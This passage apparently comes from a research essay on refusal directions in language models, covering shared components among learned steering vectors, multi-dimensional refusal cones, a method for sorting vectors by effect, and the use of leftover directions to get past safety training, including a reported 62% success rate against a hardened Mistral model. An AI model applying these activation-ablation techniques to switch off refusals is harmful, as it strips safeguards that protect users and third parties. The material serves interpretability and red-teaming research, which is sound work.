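These directions also share a component. With cosines around 0.5 between them, ablating one direction removes about half of the shared signal, and ablating the average of 11 removes about 92%. The low figures for single categories are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that ablating the general safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, so they may depend heavily on the choice of test prompts.

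Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of entries active in most kinds of refusal, and a larger set specific to one or a few. This supports the view that refusal involves one primary component and many specific ones, at least for directions computed from labelled examples.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched with gradients instead. They trained a direction so that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination

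$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone, and they found cones with several dimensions. Within a cone, the average of several working directions also works, so the success of Mack's mean vector doesn't require a single true direction at its centre.

Wollschläger and colleagues also show that perpendicular directions needn't be independent. Ablating one direction at an early layer can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears at later layers. They therefore use a stricter criterion, that intervening on either direction must not affect the other anywhere in the network. Several refusal directions still met this criterion. This is the best evidence so far that refusal involves more than one mechanism, but it supports several mechanisms, not 240 or 800.

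The label "request is harmless" may be wrong for some of Mack's vectors. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates the direction for judging a request harmful from the direction for refusing it. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing. A vector that causes compliance might act on either step, and the compliance score doesn't show which.

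A mixture of explanations fits the evidence better than any single one. A large shared component seems to account for the ablation results and much of the overlap among the 240 vectors. The parts specific to each vector affect style and perhaps, in a few cases, act through separate mechanisms. If the vectors were only noisy copies of one another, it would be hard to explain why some individual vectors beat the mean, or why there are 800 perpendicular ones.

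### Sorting a run's directions

Someone with 512 learned vectors and limited time to read completions can sort them before settling any of these questions:

1. Group the vectors by their effect on the model. For each vector, record the change at the last token position of the target layer on a dozen prompts, join these changes into one long vector, and cluster by cosine. The prompts should include harmless requests, where two vectors that both switch off refusal may still differ in style or language. Clustering the input directions instead would miss perpendicular vectors with the same effect.

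2. Within each group, look at the matrix of dot products between input directions, including their signs. Its eigenvalues can separate cases that an average cannot. For Mack's 240 vectors, one shared direction in unequal amounts would give a largest eigenvalue of about 41% of the total, with all the others small. Several families of equal standing would give one nearer 36%, followed by a few more large ones.

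3. Subtract the group's mean direction from each vector, rescale the remainder, and steer with it, using random vectors of the same length as a control. Vectors whose remainders still produce the behaviour deserve separate attention.

4. Replace the group with one merged factor and see how much worse the DCT fits the slice.

Mack proposed the fourth step as a test for noisy copies, using the error in the Hessian. For an exponential DCT, the test doesn't require the Hessian. One can run the slice once on the group's mean direction, use the result as the new output direction, solve for the strengths again, and measure how much $b^\top\alpha$ falls.

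In the toy slice with $R = 1$, merging two equally strong exponential circuits whose input directions have a dot product of 0.36 loses 11% of the fit if they write to the same output direction, and 44% if their output directions are perpendicular. On a real run, merging the same number of unrelated factors would give a baseline for comparison.

Which vector to keep from a group depends on what it will be used for. For steering, it makes sense to keep whichever of the leading few has the fewest side effects, because directions that control the same behaviour can differ considerably in their side effects. For example, ablating the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained with gradients lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, by about 40% less on average than ablating directions from the subtraction method.

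The duplicates are worth keeping for testing a model's defences. Mack argues that safety training probably suppresses only the most obvious harmful direction and leaves the others available to an attacker. His best vector succeeded on 62% of harmful requests to the Mistral model trained to answer them with gibberish. The developers of that training had reported 6.2% for an earlier attack on the model's internal activations. The result fits his argument, but a single direction that was incompletely suppressed could also explain it. Repeating the attack after training the model against the mean of the working vectors would help distinguish these explanations.
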